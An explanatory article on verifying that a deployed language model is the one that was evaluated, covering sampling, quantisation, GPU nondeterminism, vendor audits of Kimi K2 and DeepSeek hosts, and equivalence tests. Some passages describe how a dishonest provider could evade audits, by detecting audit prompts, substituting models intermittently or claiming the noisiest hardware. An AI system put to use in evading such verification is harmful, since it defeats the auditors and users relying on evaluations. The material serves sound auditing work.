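# Verifying that a deployed AI model is the one that was evaluated when its hardware does not reproduce results exactly

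## What has to match, and why running the model again does not settle it

Verifying a deployed AI model means establishing that the system people use runs the same model that someone tested beforehand. This is necessary because testing and use usually happen in different places. For example, a laboratory tests how readily a language model helps with dangerous requests and publishes the result, then a cloud company serves the model to customers from its own machines. The cloud company is the provider, which runs the deployed model and claims that it is the evaluated one. The verifier is the auditor, customer or official body that checks this claim.

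If a deployed model answers a prompt from the evaluation differently than the evaluated model did, that does not prove the provider replaced the model. The provider may have put a cheaper model behind the same name, but it may also have changed nothing, since large models on ordinary hardware often give different text when the same prompt is run twice. Or it may have kept the model and broken another part of the system that serves it, which can be just as bad for anyone relying on the evaluation.

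In August 2025, the same model scored differently depending on which company hosted it. The model was gpt-oss-120b, whose weights OpenAI released for anyone to run. *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) reports scores that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis collected by running the model on a mathematics competition 32 times at each of eleven hosts. The median score was 93.3% at six of the hosts, 80% at Microsoft Azure and 36.7% at a company called CompactifAI. CompactifAI advertises heavily compressed versions of open models, which probably explains its score. Azure scored lower because an old version of its serving software ignored the setting for how long the model should reason, and its score rose to 93.3% once Microsoft fixed this. Nobody could have worked out from the scores alone which host had altered the weights.

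### From weights to a token

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and a large model has billions of them. The model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each one into a vector. A stack of layers then multiplies these vectors by matrices of weights and applies simple functions in between. The intermediate vectors are called activations. A final matrix multiplication gives each token in the vocabulary a score, called a logit, for how well it would continue the text.

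Sampling turns the logits into an actual token. The standard rule gives token *i*, with logit ℓᵢ, the probability

pᵢ = exp(ℓᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(ℓⱼ / T),

where T is the temperature. Three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0 get about 67%, 24% and 9% at T = 1, and about 87%, 12% and 2% at T = 0.5. At temperature zero the software simply takes the highest logit, which practitioners call greedy decoding. Two more settings trim the unlikely tokens: top-k keeps only the k highest logits, and top-p keeps the smallest leading group whose probabilities add up to p.

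Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) explain in *DiFR* that most current serving software draws a random number for each candidate token from a fixed distribution (the Gumbel distribution), multiplies it by T, adds it to the token's logit and picks the token with the largest total. The random numbers come from a seed, so a verifier with the same seed and exactly the same logits will always get the same token. The software then adds that token to the text and repeats the whole computation for the next one.

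Quantisation means storing the weights, or the activations, with fewer bits. Weights often come as 16-bit numbers. Four bits can represent only 16 values, so on a grid from −0.8 to 0.7 in steps of 0.1, a weight of 0.237 is rounded to 0.2. Storing the weights in four bits shrinks a model with 70 billion of them from 140 gigabytes to roughly 35. The model then needs fewer chips, which gives providers a reason to quantise, but all its logits shift slightly. Whether that counts as a deviation depends on what the evaluators tested. NVIDIA's *Kimi-K2-Thinking*, a model page, describes that model as 4-bit from the start, so a provider that serves it in four bits is not deviating.

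### Why an honest second run can differ

Computers round numbers to a limited number of digits, so the result of adding several numbers can depend on the order in which they are added. For example, if a computer keeps three significant digits, (1000 + 4) + 4 gives 1000, because 1004 rounds to 1000 at each step. But 1000 + (4 + 4) gives 1010, because the two small numbers first add up to 8, and 1008 rounds to 1010.

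A chip adds up thousands of products for each entry of a matrix product. The order in which it adds them, called the reduction order, can vary with the chip, the software and even the number of other requests on the server. A different order can shift the logits slightly. This usually doesn't change the output, because the top token leads by a wide margin. But when two tokens are nearly tied, a tiny shift can put the other one first, and the model then continues from different text. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which Qwen-3-235B produced 80 different outputs when given the same input 1,000 times, using the same serving software and greedy decoding.

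In their own measurements, more than 98% of tokens matched when the provider and verifier shared a seed and the verifier scored the provider's text token by token. At exactly 98%, if tokens were independent, a 300-token answer would match in full about once in 430 attempts. Requiring identical text therefore rejects honest providers. It also lets dishonest ones through, because a lightly quantised model picks the same token as the original most of the time, so the wrong weights can produce an identical short answer.

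### Same weights, same configuration, same behaviour

People use "the same model" for three different claims. One is about the weight file: every number in the deployed copy equals the evaluated number, bit for bit. (An analog chip, which stores weights as physical quantities, cannot satisfy this exactly.)

A broader claim covers the full configuration, meaning everything besides the input that determines the output. *Ventor-QTest* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) breaks a provider's claim into model family, version, numerical precision, decoding and serving settings, and interface conventions such as the format of tool calls. The longer list in *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) adds the program that splits text into tokens, the templates that wrap the user's message, hidden prompts, and the rules for when to stop.

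The remaining claim is behavioural, that the deployed system's outputs differ from the evaluated system's by less than a stated amount on a stated measure. Somebody has to choose that amount and justify it.

Kimi K2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shows how the weights can be right while the behaviour is badly off. Much of its use depends on tool calls, structured requests by which a model asks the surrounding program to run a search, say. On 4,000 test requests Moonshot's own service produced 1,286 valid tool calls. An engineer who loaded the published weights into vLLM, a widely used open-source serving program, got 218. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* traces the gap to three faults, all of them in the handling of text around the model:

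- vLLM silently dropped a parameter, so the prompt ended without the marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the model carried on with plain text.
- Where an earlier message was empty, vLLM converted the empty text into a list, and the printed form of that list ended up in the prompt.
- The part of vLLM that reads tool calls crashed on any call whose identifier had an unexpected format, and threw the call away.

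Two models can also behave the same, at least on a given measure, while their weights differ. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, trained text classifiers to tell the outputs of four models from those of their 8-bit versions. Accuracy stayed between about 49% and 52%, no better than guessing. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the classifiers may just have been poor tests, but it does show that different weights need not change the text in a way that a reader or a classifier would notice. Conversely, the 80 outputs of Qwen-3-235B came from one configuration, as far as anyone had recorded it, yet they fail a behavioural standard that allows no difference.

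Readers of a safety evaluation presumably care about behaviour, since that is what it measured, but evidence about behaviour covers only the inputs that someone tried. Fine-tuning (further training on new data) could change a model's response to one rare kind of request while barely changing its average behaviour on ordinary prompts. A verified configuration supports conclusions about untested inputs, which is the main reason to verify the stricter claims.

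### What the verifier can see

Most customers see only text. Some services also return log-probabilities, which are the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to the chosen token and sometimes to a few alternatives. These carry far more information per token than the text does. Cai and colleagues surveyed eleven services in March 2025. At each position, OpenAI and DeepSeek returned the top 20 log-probabilities, three others returned the top five, two returned only the chosen token's, and four, including Anthropic, returned none. Providers can also reduce access. Several large ones removed or restricted an interface feature after researchers showed that they could use it to reconstruct full sets of logits.

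Activations provide more direct evidence of the computation, but the provider has to send them, usually in compressed form. According to Karvonen and colleagues, existing schemes require 5 to 20 bytes per token.

Access to weights can mean having a copy of the evaluated weights or being able to examine the ones the provider has deployed. A verifier with its own copy can do a reference run, in which it runs the evaluated model on hardware and software it trusts, and compare the results with the provider's text, log-probabilities or activations. Anyone with enough chips can do this for an open-weight model. Song points out that a closed model's customer lacks the weights, the hidden prompts and the seed. Access to the deployed weights is rarer still, and would let the verifier compare the files themselves. Even a perfect match between the files does not show that the server uses the deployed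 file to answer customers. To check that, the verifier needs some form of access to the machine, either by inspection or through signed statements from the chip about what is loaded onto it.

### What may have changed

The crudest deviation is serving another model under the same name, such as a smaller one from the same family, an older version, or one trained to imitate the original. Undisclosed quantisation is subtler and saves money on every request. Fine-tuning does not necessarily save money. Cai and colleagues mention a provider under heavy load that reroutes requests to a variant fine-tuned on different data, perhaps with no bad intent, and warn that such changes might affect a model's safety.

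Sampling and prompting can change while the weights stay the same. A provider may alter the temperature, shorten the reasoning, drop old parts of a long conversation or insert a hidden prompt that is cheaper to run. Software bugs can also change the output. Karvonen and colleagues describe one at Anthropic that went unnoticed for weeks and kept the most likely tokens from being sampled, so some responses to English prompts contained Thai or Chinese characters.

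Any of these can be intermittent. A provider might send only one request in ten to the substitute, or recognise audit prompts and answer those with the genuine model. For this reason, Wu and colleagues treat the service as a process that changes over time. They note that a test based on text can reject the provider's claim on the prompts it used, but cannot show which component changed or whether anyone meant to change it.

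### The Kimi K2 vendors

Moonshot AI had a commercial interest in this problem because other companies were selling access to its Kimi K2 model. "Kimi K2 performance is inconsistent across API vendors," it wrote in *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025). Its test runs a fixed set of prompts through each vendor and compares the tool calls with those of the official service. EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, which documents an adapted version, describes the same procedure. One score, the trigger F1, measures how closely the vendor's deployment matches the official one in which prompts lead to a tool call. It is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of prompts triggering a call at the vendor that also do so at the official service, and recall, the share of prompts triggering a call at the official service that also do so at the vendor. The other score, schema accuracy,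 is the share of tool calls whose arguments have the declared form.

In its November 2025 table for K2-0905, Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* reported a schema accuracy of 100% for several vendors and 71.96% for Together. When Moonshot reran its own service against its earlier answers, the trigger score averaged only 84%, with a low of 82.71%, so it accepted anything above 80%. That spread is an example of benign variation, the range of results among configurations that the verifier accepts as honest. Groq, with a trigger score of 69.52%, and Nebius, with 50.60%, fall well outside that range.

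It is still unclear from their scores what went wrong. The repaired vLLM deployment's trigger score rose to 83.57%, level with the official reruns, but its schema accuracy stayed at 76%, partly because the model sometimes called tools that the request had not offered. Moonshot's service prevents this with an extra component that blocks such calls as the model writes them. Part of the official behaviour therefore came from outside the published weights. Together's low schema score may have had a similar cause, though this cannot be confirmed from the table.

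Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, published with the Kimi K2.6 model in 2026, reports similar results. It attributes a significant portion of the odd benchmark scores that users reported to misused sampling settings, and calls the remaining gap between third-party services and Moonshot's own "widespread". The test suite had by then grown to six checks, including image reading, long mathematical answers and programming, and took about 15 hours on two eight-chip servers. Moonshot promised a public ranking of vendors but published no vendor scores with the announcement.

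Wu and colleagues at Tencent ran a comparable audit on seven services offering DeepSeek models. They sent each of 12 fixed prompts many times, sorted the replies into categories, and measured how far the proportions were from the official probabilities using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when there is no difference. The official service scored −0.0007 after a correction for chance. The six third parties ranged from 0.12 to 0.57, and the test rejected a match for every one. The differences had little detectable relation to accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, so a vendor can fail a strict comparison of probabilities and still score normally on a benchmark. Both audits should be read with some caution because Moonshot competes with the vendors it ranks and Tencent's cloud business competes with several of those it tested.

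### How to read a detection rate

Moonshot's 80% line is a threshold, and a test with any threshold can flag an honest deployment or miss a deviating one. The false positive rate is the share of honest deployments that the test flags. The detection rate, or power, is the share of deviating deployments that it flags. A stricter threshold raises both rates.

*API-TAIL* (2026), a test that uses text alone, had a false positive rate of at most 6.9% on each of 26 honest services. If the rate were 6.9% for all of them, a verifier that audited each service once would expect to wrongly accuse nearly two. When a provider replaced 10% of responses with another model's, the test detected the change at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings.

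Researchers often report a test's AUC (the area under the curve of detection rate plotted against false positive rate), a single number that does not depend on the threshold. The AUC is the probability that the test gives a randomly chosen deviating deployment a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen honest one, counting ties as half. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. A test with a high AUC can still have a poor detection rate at the very low false positive rates that an official accusation would require.

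All these figures depend on which configurations the verifier counts as honest. When Karvonen and colleagues pooled results from two types of NVIDIA chip, the A100 and the H200, the honest scores for one model varied more, which made it harder to detect a change in sampling temperature from 1.0 to 1.1. The test performed strongly again when the provider and the verifier used the same type of chip.

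## Where digital inference stops being exactly reproducible

When two honest runs of a model give different numbers, the cause is either nondeterminism or non-invariance. Nondeterminism means repeated runs differ even though every recorded condition is the same. Non-invariance means results repeat exactly under fixed conditions but change when a condition such as the number of requests on the server changes. A verifier can deal with non-invariance by recreating the conditions from a record. Nondeterminism is harder to deal with because the usual records don't capture its cause.

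A graphics processor (GPU) can repeat a calculation exactly and still give a different result when the same input is processed in a larger batch. Engineers have often blamed nondeterminism on the unpredictable order in which GPUs, which providers mostly use to run models, finish the thousands of small computations they carry out at once. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) tested this explanation on a single matrix product. The same product, repeated 1,000 times on one GPU, gave exactly the same bits every time. But one row computed by itself differed by up to 1,669 from the same row computed as part of a batch of 2,048. That example exaggerates the effect, since it adds up thousands of products as large as a million that mostly cancel.

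In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) ran the same kind of test on whole language models, including Mistral, Qwen, DeepSeek and GLM models. The software was unmodified, with no settings to make it deterministic, and the prompts were typically 10,000 tokens long. Repeated runs gave identical bits as long as the chip type, software, quantisation format, batch size and division of work among chips stayed the same. Outputs also matched across different cards of the same type, tested with A100s rented from two cloud companies. The only exceptions were some models with integer-quantised weights.

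### What changes the order of addition

Most of a language model's arithmetic happens in matrix units, circuits that multiply small blocks of two matrices and add up the products. For 16-bit numbers, a matrix unit in NVIDIA's A100, called a tensor core, adds eight products at a time to a running total. Before adding, it lines up all the numbers with the largest one and cuts off any bits outside a 26-bit window. Other NVIDIA generations group the products differently or keep a different number of bits. Software cannot change this behavior, so the verifier needs the same type of chip or an exact imitation of it.

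"The same type" has to be defined fairly narrowly. Cankaya ran one 1,134-token prompt on seven NVIDIA products. Two versions of the A100 matched each other, as did two versions of the H100 and the H200. Every other pair differed, including the A100 and the A40, even though both belong to NVIDIA's Ampere generation.

Above the matrix unit, the order of addition depends on the kernel, the low-level program that carries out one operation on the chip. NVIDIA's standard library, cuBLAS, has many kernels for multiplying matrices and selects one based partly on the matrices' shapes. Some kernels use split-K, which *LLM-42* (2026) describes as a common optimisation. They cut each long sum into pieces, add up the pieces on different parts of the chip, and combine the partial totals. With four pieces, a sum of 4,000 products becomes four sums of 1,000 each, so the intermediate totals are rounded differently.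 cuBLAS selects kernels by fixed rules, so the same shapes on the same chip with the same library version always give the same order.

Some software instead times several candidate kernels on the machine and keeps the fastest, which is called autotuning. In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) ran the same search on three types of GPU, and it picked the same kernel settings on all three for only three of nine matrix shapes. When they repeated the search on one GPU, the selected settings changed for one of the nine shapes, because small timing fluctuations can change which of several nearly equal candidates is fastest. Saving the selected settings and reusing them would prevent this variation.

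Autotuning caused much of the variation that Schlögl, Hofer and Böhme measured in *Causes and Effects of Unanticipated Numerical Deviations in Neural Network Inference Frameworks* (2023). They ran image classifiers on 75 platforms, 64 with ordinary processors (CPUs) and 11 with GPUs. The same trained model and input gave up to 26 different output vectors, although the predicted label rarely changed. Each CPU always gave the same results when a run was repeated. Results differed between CPUs mainly because some process more numbers per instruction and some spread the work over more cores.

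On the GPUs, 39 of 99 outputs failed to repeat. The software timed each candidate algorithm only once before the first run, so a brief delay could change which one it chose. In 33 runs, a single P100 card used six different sequences of algorithms and produced four different results. Controlling for the identified causes made the outputs repeatable, so the apparent randomness came from a condition that nobody would normally record. These counts come from image models and software of that period, so they are a poor guide to how many variants to expect from a language model today.

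### Batch size and the division of work

Servers process several requests together because this uses the chip more efficiently. The number of requests in a batch varies with demand and changes the shape of the matrices, which can change which kernel the server uses. A customer who sends the same prompt at a quiet time and a busy one may therefore get different results, even if the server is entirely deterministic. Thinking Machines considers this the main reason hosted models give different results for the same prompt.

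Changing the batch size does not always change the results. While a model reads a prompt, the number of rows in its matrices is the batch size times the prompt length. A long prompt already makes the matrices large, so adding requests eventually stops affecting the choice of kernel. In Cankaya's tests, batch size made no difference once prompts exceeded about 4,000 tokens. While a model generates text, each request contributes only one row at a time. During generation, neighbouring batch sizes, such as 4 and 5, sometimes gave identical results, but less often as the text grew longer. The content of the other requests in the batch never affected the results.

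How the server splits a prompt can also change the result. Attention, which combines information from earlier tokens, sums over those tokens, usually in blocks. Thinking Machines gives the example of a kernel that uses blocks of 32 tokens and processes stored and new tokens separately. If 80 tokens are stored and 48 are new, the kernel needs three blocks for the stored tokens and two for the new ones. If all 128 arrive together, it needs four. To recreate either sum, the verifier needs to know the batch size at each step and how the server split the prompt. Batch-invariant kernels remove the need to record the batch size because they add in the same order whatever it is.

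Large models also have to be spread over several chips. In pipeline parallelism, each chip handles some of the layers and passes its results on. This adds no new sums, and Cankaya got the same results from Mistral Small 3 on one, two and four A100s. In tensor parallelism, several chips share a single matrix product. Each may compute part of a sum, and combining the partial totals makes the rounding depend on the number of chips. The provider has to keep this number fixed or record it. If different groups of chips read prompts and generate text, the provider has to do this for each group.

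### Approximate functions and software versions

Results can also differ because chips and software libraries approximate some functions differently. Language models use exponentials to turn scores into probabilities, and square roots to keep activations at a suitable scale. IEEE 754, the usual standard for computer arithmetic, fixes the exact result of basic operations such as addition but allows approximate results for exponentials. NVIDIA GPUs use built-in lookup tables for exponentials and for the reciprocals of square roots. Cankaya found results that differed from the correctly rounded value by up to two units in the last binary place. The tables vary between chip generations but always return the same answer for the same input, so using the same chip type is enough to reproduce these results. Sines and cosines, which many models use to encode each token's position, depend instead on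 the mathematical library, so the verifier needs the same version of it.

Software updates can replace kernels or change how the library selects them. On the A100, updating CUDA, NVIDIA's programming toolkit, from version 12.8 to 12.9 changed nothing. Updating from 11.8 to an early version 12 changed the activations by 1–5%, measured as the length of the difference vector relative to the original. Because the effect of an update can't be predicted from its version number, it is safest to record exactly what software was used. As *Deterministic LLM Inference Across GPU Kernels* (2026) points out, two programs can also each repeat their own results and still disagree with each other.

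Cooper and colleagues found that a change in the prompt had produced what looked like a hardware effect. The standard prompt template for Llama 3.2 inserts the current date, so test runs that continued past midnight gave the model different prompts. This changed the measured disagreement between GPUs by up to 37.6 percentage points. They solved the problem by using the same date in every prompt.

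### Atomic additions

All the causes so far are forms of non-invariance, at least once someone has recorded the relevant condition. Atomic additions, by contrast, can make the same batch give different results on the same card with no change in any setting. This happens because many parts of the chip add their partial totals directly to the same place in memory. The hardware guarantees that every total is counted, but it doesn't fix the order. The order depends on which part finishes first, which can vary with memory delays, clock speed and temperature.

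Atomic additions are uncommon in language models. Thinking Machines found none in a typical forward pass (one trip through all the layers), and *God Does Not Play Dice* (2026) also calls them uncommon. Cankaya traced the exceptions to certain dequantisation kernels, which convert weights stored as small integers back into ordinary numbers during a matrix product.

For Qwen3-8B, whether runs repeated exactly depended more on the kernel than on the quantisation itself. Runs repeated exactly when the model was quantised with a method called AWQ, and also when it was quantised with another method, GPTQ, and vLLM used its Marlin kernel. With Marlin switched off, vLLM ran the GPTQ version on a fallback kernel whose source code contains atomic additions, and repeated runs diverged. Runs of Kimi-K2-Thinking, the model released in four bits, also diverged, and Cankaya again traced this to dequantisation.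 More detailed records of the settings would not help in such cases. The provider has to use a different kernel, or the verifier has to accept an approximate match.

### Expert routing

In a mixture-of-experts model, many layers contain alternative sub-networks called experts. A small router scores the experts for each token and sends the token to the few with the highest scores. When two experts are nearly tied, a rounding difference could change which one receives the token, and so which weights are applied to it. A tiny numerical difference can then become much larger within a single layer.

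But routing itself is deterministic, so fixing everything that affects the router's scores also fixes the routing. The Qwen3 code that Cankaya inspected adds the experts' outputs in a fixed order. Qwen3-30B-A3B, GLM-4.6 and a DeepSeek model gave identical log-probabilities on repeated runs with about 120,000 tokens of context.

However, the verifier may need to know more about the batch if the model is a mixture of experts. In such a model, the text of the other requests determines how many tokens reach each expert, and therefore the shape of that expert's matrix product. In principle, two batches of the same size could give different results for the same request. Cankaya never saw the content of other requests affect a result, but the batch-size measurements in the paper's tables come from Qwen2.5-7B, which has no experts. Until someone tests this directly, recording whole batches would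 be safer for mixture-of-experts models.

### Which causes have the largest effect

Cankaya ranks the causes roughly by the size of their effect. Quantisation format and numerical precision have the largest effect, followed by the choice of attention program and then the type of chip. Batch size, tensor parallelism and whether the model is reading or generating have the smallest. When several causes are present, their effects roughly add up.

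In a comparison of A100 and H100 chips, switching chips and also using the wrong 4-bit format changed the log-probabilities for a prompt 26.7 times as much as switching chips alone. The ratio was 10.5 for the wrong attention program and only 1.08 for the wrong batch size. A verifier with a different type of chip would therefore have little chance of noticing a false claim about batch size. Yet batch size changes more often than any other condition in normal service, and its small effect is enough to change what a model writes.

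### How a rounding difference changes the text

Thinking Machines ran the experiment that Karvonen and colleagues cite, in which Qwen3-235B gave 80 different outputs in 1,000 greedy runs of the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman". Each output was 1,000 tokens long, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 outputs began with the same 102 tokens, ending in "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". At the next token, 992 continued towards "Queens, New York" and eight towards "New York City". After that, the model was working from different text, so later differences no longer depended on rounding alone. With batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 outputs were identical. This is consistent with batch size causing the differences, although the test used only one prompt.

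*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li et al., 2025) reports the probabilities at one such split. In one run, the model gave "know" 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another, under different conditions, it gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, so greedy decoding chose "have" instead. The model was using BF16, a 16-bit format that keeps only about two or three significant decimal digits. The probabilities in the first run correspond to a gap of 0.125 between the two logits, which is the distance between neighbouring BF16 numbers in the range from 16 to 32. If the logits were in that range, they were one rounding step apart in the first run and practically tied in the second.

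Cooper and colleagues turn this into a formula. Let g be the gap between the two highest logits, and Δ the amount by which a change of hardware shifts that gap. The chosen token can change only if the shift is larger than the gap and goes in the right direction. If gaps and shifts are independent, the probability of a change at any one token is about

p = ½ · P(g < |Δ|),

and the probability that an answer of L tokens changes somewhere is 1 − (1 − p)^L.

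In their measurements, the median shift between GPU types in BF16 was 0.063. For small values of x, the share of tokens with a gap below x was about 0.06x to 0.17x, depending on the model. At 0.1x, about 0.63% of tokens have a gap smaller than the median shift, and half of those would change, so p is about 0.3%. A 500-token answer then has roughly an 80% chance of diverging. This estimate is rough because it uses the median shift for every token, but it agrees with what they observed. Depending on the model and benchmark, 31% to 100% of problems produced different text on at least one pair of GPU types.

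A model that generates different text often still reaches the right answer, but not always. Yuan and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek under twelve combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. Its accuracy on a mathematics competition had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the twelve. In FP32, a 32-bit format, the standard deviation was zero. Higher precision makes the shifts smaller and token changes rarer, but Cooper and colleagues still found occasional differences between GPUs when using 32-bit arithmetic.

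The problem remains when sampling at a higher temperature, because the probabilities themselves shift. *Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) measured token probabilities on three NVIDIA GPUs and Huawei's Ascend 910 while changing the other prompts in the batch. Probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 shifted much more than those near 0 or 1. The sampling formula explains most of this difference. At a temperature of 1, a small change δ in a token's logit changes its probability p by about p(1 − p)δ, which is 0.25δ at p = 0.5 and 0.01δ at p = 0.99.

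### Moving a model to another family of chips

Moving a model from NVIDIA GPUs to another company's chips changes many of these conditions. It also changes the compiler, the program that translates a model's operations into instructions for the chip. A compiler may merge a multiplication and an addition into one step, which rounds once instead of twice. It may also use a more precise number format than the programmer specified. Cooper and colleagues describe exact agreement between vendors as an open problem.

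Anthropic runs its Claude models on NVIDIA GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. It says it aims to give users responses of the same quality on all three, a behavioural standard that does not require bit-identical results. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) explains how three faults in its serving systems made responses worse in August and early September that year.

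One was a routing error that, from 5 August, sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers Anthropic had set up for much longer contexts, up to a million tokens. At first this affected 0.8% of requests. A routine change to how Anthropic distributed traffic then made it worse, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16%. Follow-up requests tended to go to the same server, so some users got repeated bad responses while others noticed nothing.

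Another fault began on 25 August with a wrong setting on the TPU servers. A performance optimisation occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, which produced obvious syntax errors in code and the Thai and Chinese characters that Karvonen and colleagues mention. They attribute the characters to missing top tokens, but Anthropic attributes the missing tokens to a separate compiler fault.

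The compiler fault was older and came from a mismatch in numerical precision. Claude computed its token probabilities in 16-bit BF16, but the TPU's vector processor works natively in 32 bits, and by default the compiler could convert some operations to the wider format. As a result, operations that should have agreed on the most likely token sometimes didn't. Suppose two tokens have probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.4005. In 32 bits the second is larger, but in BF16 both round to about 0.4004. If one operation sets a cutoff at 0.4005 and another compares the rounded values with it, both tokens fall below the cutoff and are dropped. The actual code was more complicated, but it sometimes dropped the most likely token in this general way. Anthropic put in a workaround in December 2024.

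In late August 2025, Anthropic rewrote this part of the code and removed the workaround, believing it had fixed the underlying cause. The workaround had been hiding a second bug. To find the most likely tokens quickly, the TPU software used an approximate search, which sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations. The bug's behaviour also depended on which operations ran before or after the search and whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic confirmed the fault in Claude Haiku 3.5 and suspected it in two other models. It switched to an exact search and moved some other operations to 32-bit precision.

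The post attributes none of the three faults to a change in the weights, so checking the weight file would probably have found nothing wrong. A verifier that reran prompts one at a time could also have missed the search bug if a batch size of one did not trigger it.

Anthropic's own checks included benchmarks, safety evaluations and trial releases to small groups of users. It says these missed the problems partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a wrong token in the middle of an answer may not change the score. The evaluations were also noisy, and the symptoms differed between platforms, which made the complaints look like random variation. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations in which users had seen the errors. Anthropic's remedies include evaluations that better distinguish working implementations from broken ones, and continuous quality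 checks on the systems that serve customers.

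## Choosing a tolerance, a margin and a sample size

A verifier that can't expect identical results has to decide how much difference to tolerate. It needs a score that measures how far the provider's output is from what the evaluated model would have produced, and a threshold above which it flags the provider. The verifier sets the threshold through calibration, which means running the evaluated model on the configurations it accepts as honest and seeing how high the scores get.

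Karvonen and colleagues score each token separately and average the scores over a batch, because a single token carries too little information. If the threshold is the 99th percentile of the honest batch scores, the test flags about 1% of honest batches. That rate only holds for configurations like those in the calibration set, so an honest provider whose chip the verifier never tried could exceed the threshold much more often. Very low scores don't count against a provider, since one with the same chip and software as the verifier will match it more closely than others do.

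### The cost of accepting more configurations

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the evaluated model's batch scores on an H200 average 1.0 and a quantised copy's average 1.4, both with a standard deviation of 0.1. A threshold of 1.23 flags 1% of the honest batches and 95% of the quantised ones. If the verifier also accepts A100s, where honest scores average 1.3, it has to raise the threshold to 1.53 to keep false positives at 1% on the A100. The test then catches only 9% of the quantised batches.

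More text can make up for this. With 16 times as many tokens per batch, the standard deviation falls to 0.025 and the detection rate returns to 95%. But if honest A100 scores had averaged 1.4, no amount of text would have separated the two averages. Accepting many configurations makes such overlap more likely because, as Cankaya found, rounding differences from separate causes roughly add up.

The verifier could keep a separate threshold for each hardware configuration and ask the provider which configuration it uses. But a dishonest provider would name the noisiest one, so the verifier also needs a way to check the answer.

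When Karvonen and colleagues ran the same Qwen3-30B-A3B weights with Hugging Face's software instead of vLLM, the largest deviations were about as big as those from storing the model's memory of earlier tokens in 8 bits, which was one of the changes they wanted to detect. They considered this too large to count as noise and left the Hugging Face runs out of the accepted set, but they leave it to the end user to decide whether such differences are acceptable. They also suggest the simpler method of making one small, deliberate change to a single reference system, such as storing that memory in 8 bits, and tolerating deviations up to the size of those it causes.

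A verifier can use statistics to work out how much detection power it loses by accepting a configuration, but not to decide whether to accept it. Providers will want a long list of accepted configurations so that they can use whatever chips they have, while a customer worried about quantisation will want a short one. In an official audit, the parties should probably agree on the list before anyone sees the scores.

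### Finding no difference is not finding a match

A threshold test assumes that the provider is honest unless there is enough evidence otherwise, so a small audit may miss a change in the model. For example, if the evaluated model scores 80% on a benchmark and the two systems answer separate sets of 100 questions, the standard error of the difference is √(2 × 0.8 × 0.2 / 100), or 5.7 percentage points. A standard test at the 5% level then reports a difference only when the scores are at least about 11 points apart. A deployed model that had lost 5 points would pass about 86% of the time. Providers would also have a reason to prefer small audits, since these are the easiest to pass.

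An equivalence test starts from the opposite assumption, that the systems differ by at least a stated margin, and the data have to rule this out. The same data can show a difference and still pass an equivalence test, because a real difference can be smaller than the margin. *NOLLI* (2026) compared how well 12 language models solve the same puzzles in English and Korean, using 900 pairs of puzzles per model. A difference test found a gap between the languages for four models, the largest being 4.8 points, but all 12 passed an equivalence test with a margin of 10 points.

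Often, the results show neither equivalence nor a difference. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, collected public results that compare compressed models with their originals question by question. Of 309 comparisons from one company's versions of Llama 3.1, about 17% showed equivalence within 2 points, 6% showed a detectable difference, and about 78% used an evaluation too small to show either. Similarly, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, ran a difference test on text from 31 hosted Llama services and flagged 11, but this does not prove that the other 20 matched.

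### Two one-sided tests

The usual equivalence test is the two one-sided tests procedure, or TOST. Let d be the observed difference in score between the deployed and evaluated systems, s its standard error, and m the margin. With a 5% error rate and a large sample, the deployed system passes if

(d + m) / s > 1.645 and (d − m) / s < −1.645.

The first test rules out that the deployed system is worse by m or more, and the second rules out that it is better by m or more. Passing both tests is the same as having the whole 90% confidence interval, d ± 1.645s, lie between −m and m. Each test can have a 5% error rate without correction for running two, because the true difference can't be both below −m and above m. A small audit has a wide interval, so it fails to show equivalence.

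In TOST, unlike in a difference test, the 5% error rate is the highest chance of certifying a system whose true difference is at or beyond the margin. Power is the chance of certifying a system that matches.

### Where the margin could come from

In *Equivalence Tests*, Lakens (2017) recommends setting the margin in advance, based on the smallest effect that matters. *Making 'null effects' informative*, a 2018 article on medical research, gives the example of patients rating their back pain on a 100 mm scale. They start to say they feel "slightly better" at a difference of 9 mm, so researchers can treat smaller differences as negligible.

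A safety evaluation can provide a similar reference point if someone made a decision based on its result. Suppose a developer released a model because it helped with 3% of dangerous requests in testing, and its policy sets a limit of 5%. A deployed model could be up to 2 points worse and still meet the limit. But the 3% is an estimate. If it came from 1,000 requests, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 3.9%, which leaves a margin of only 1.1 points. The verifier only needs to detect increases here, so one of the two tests is enough.

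A margin chosen for one measure may not suit another. A change of two percentage points is small relative to an accuracy of 80%, but if the rate of harmful answers rises from 3% to 5%, the model gives two-thirds more of them.

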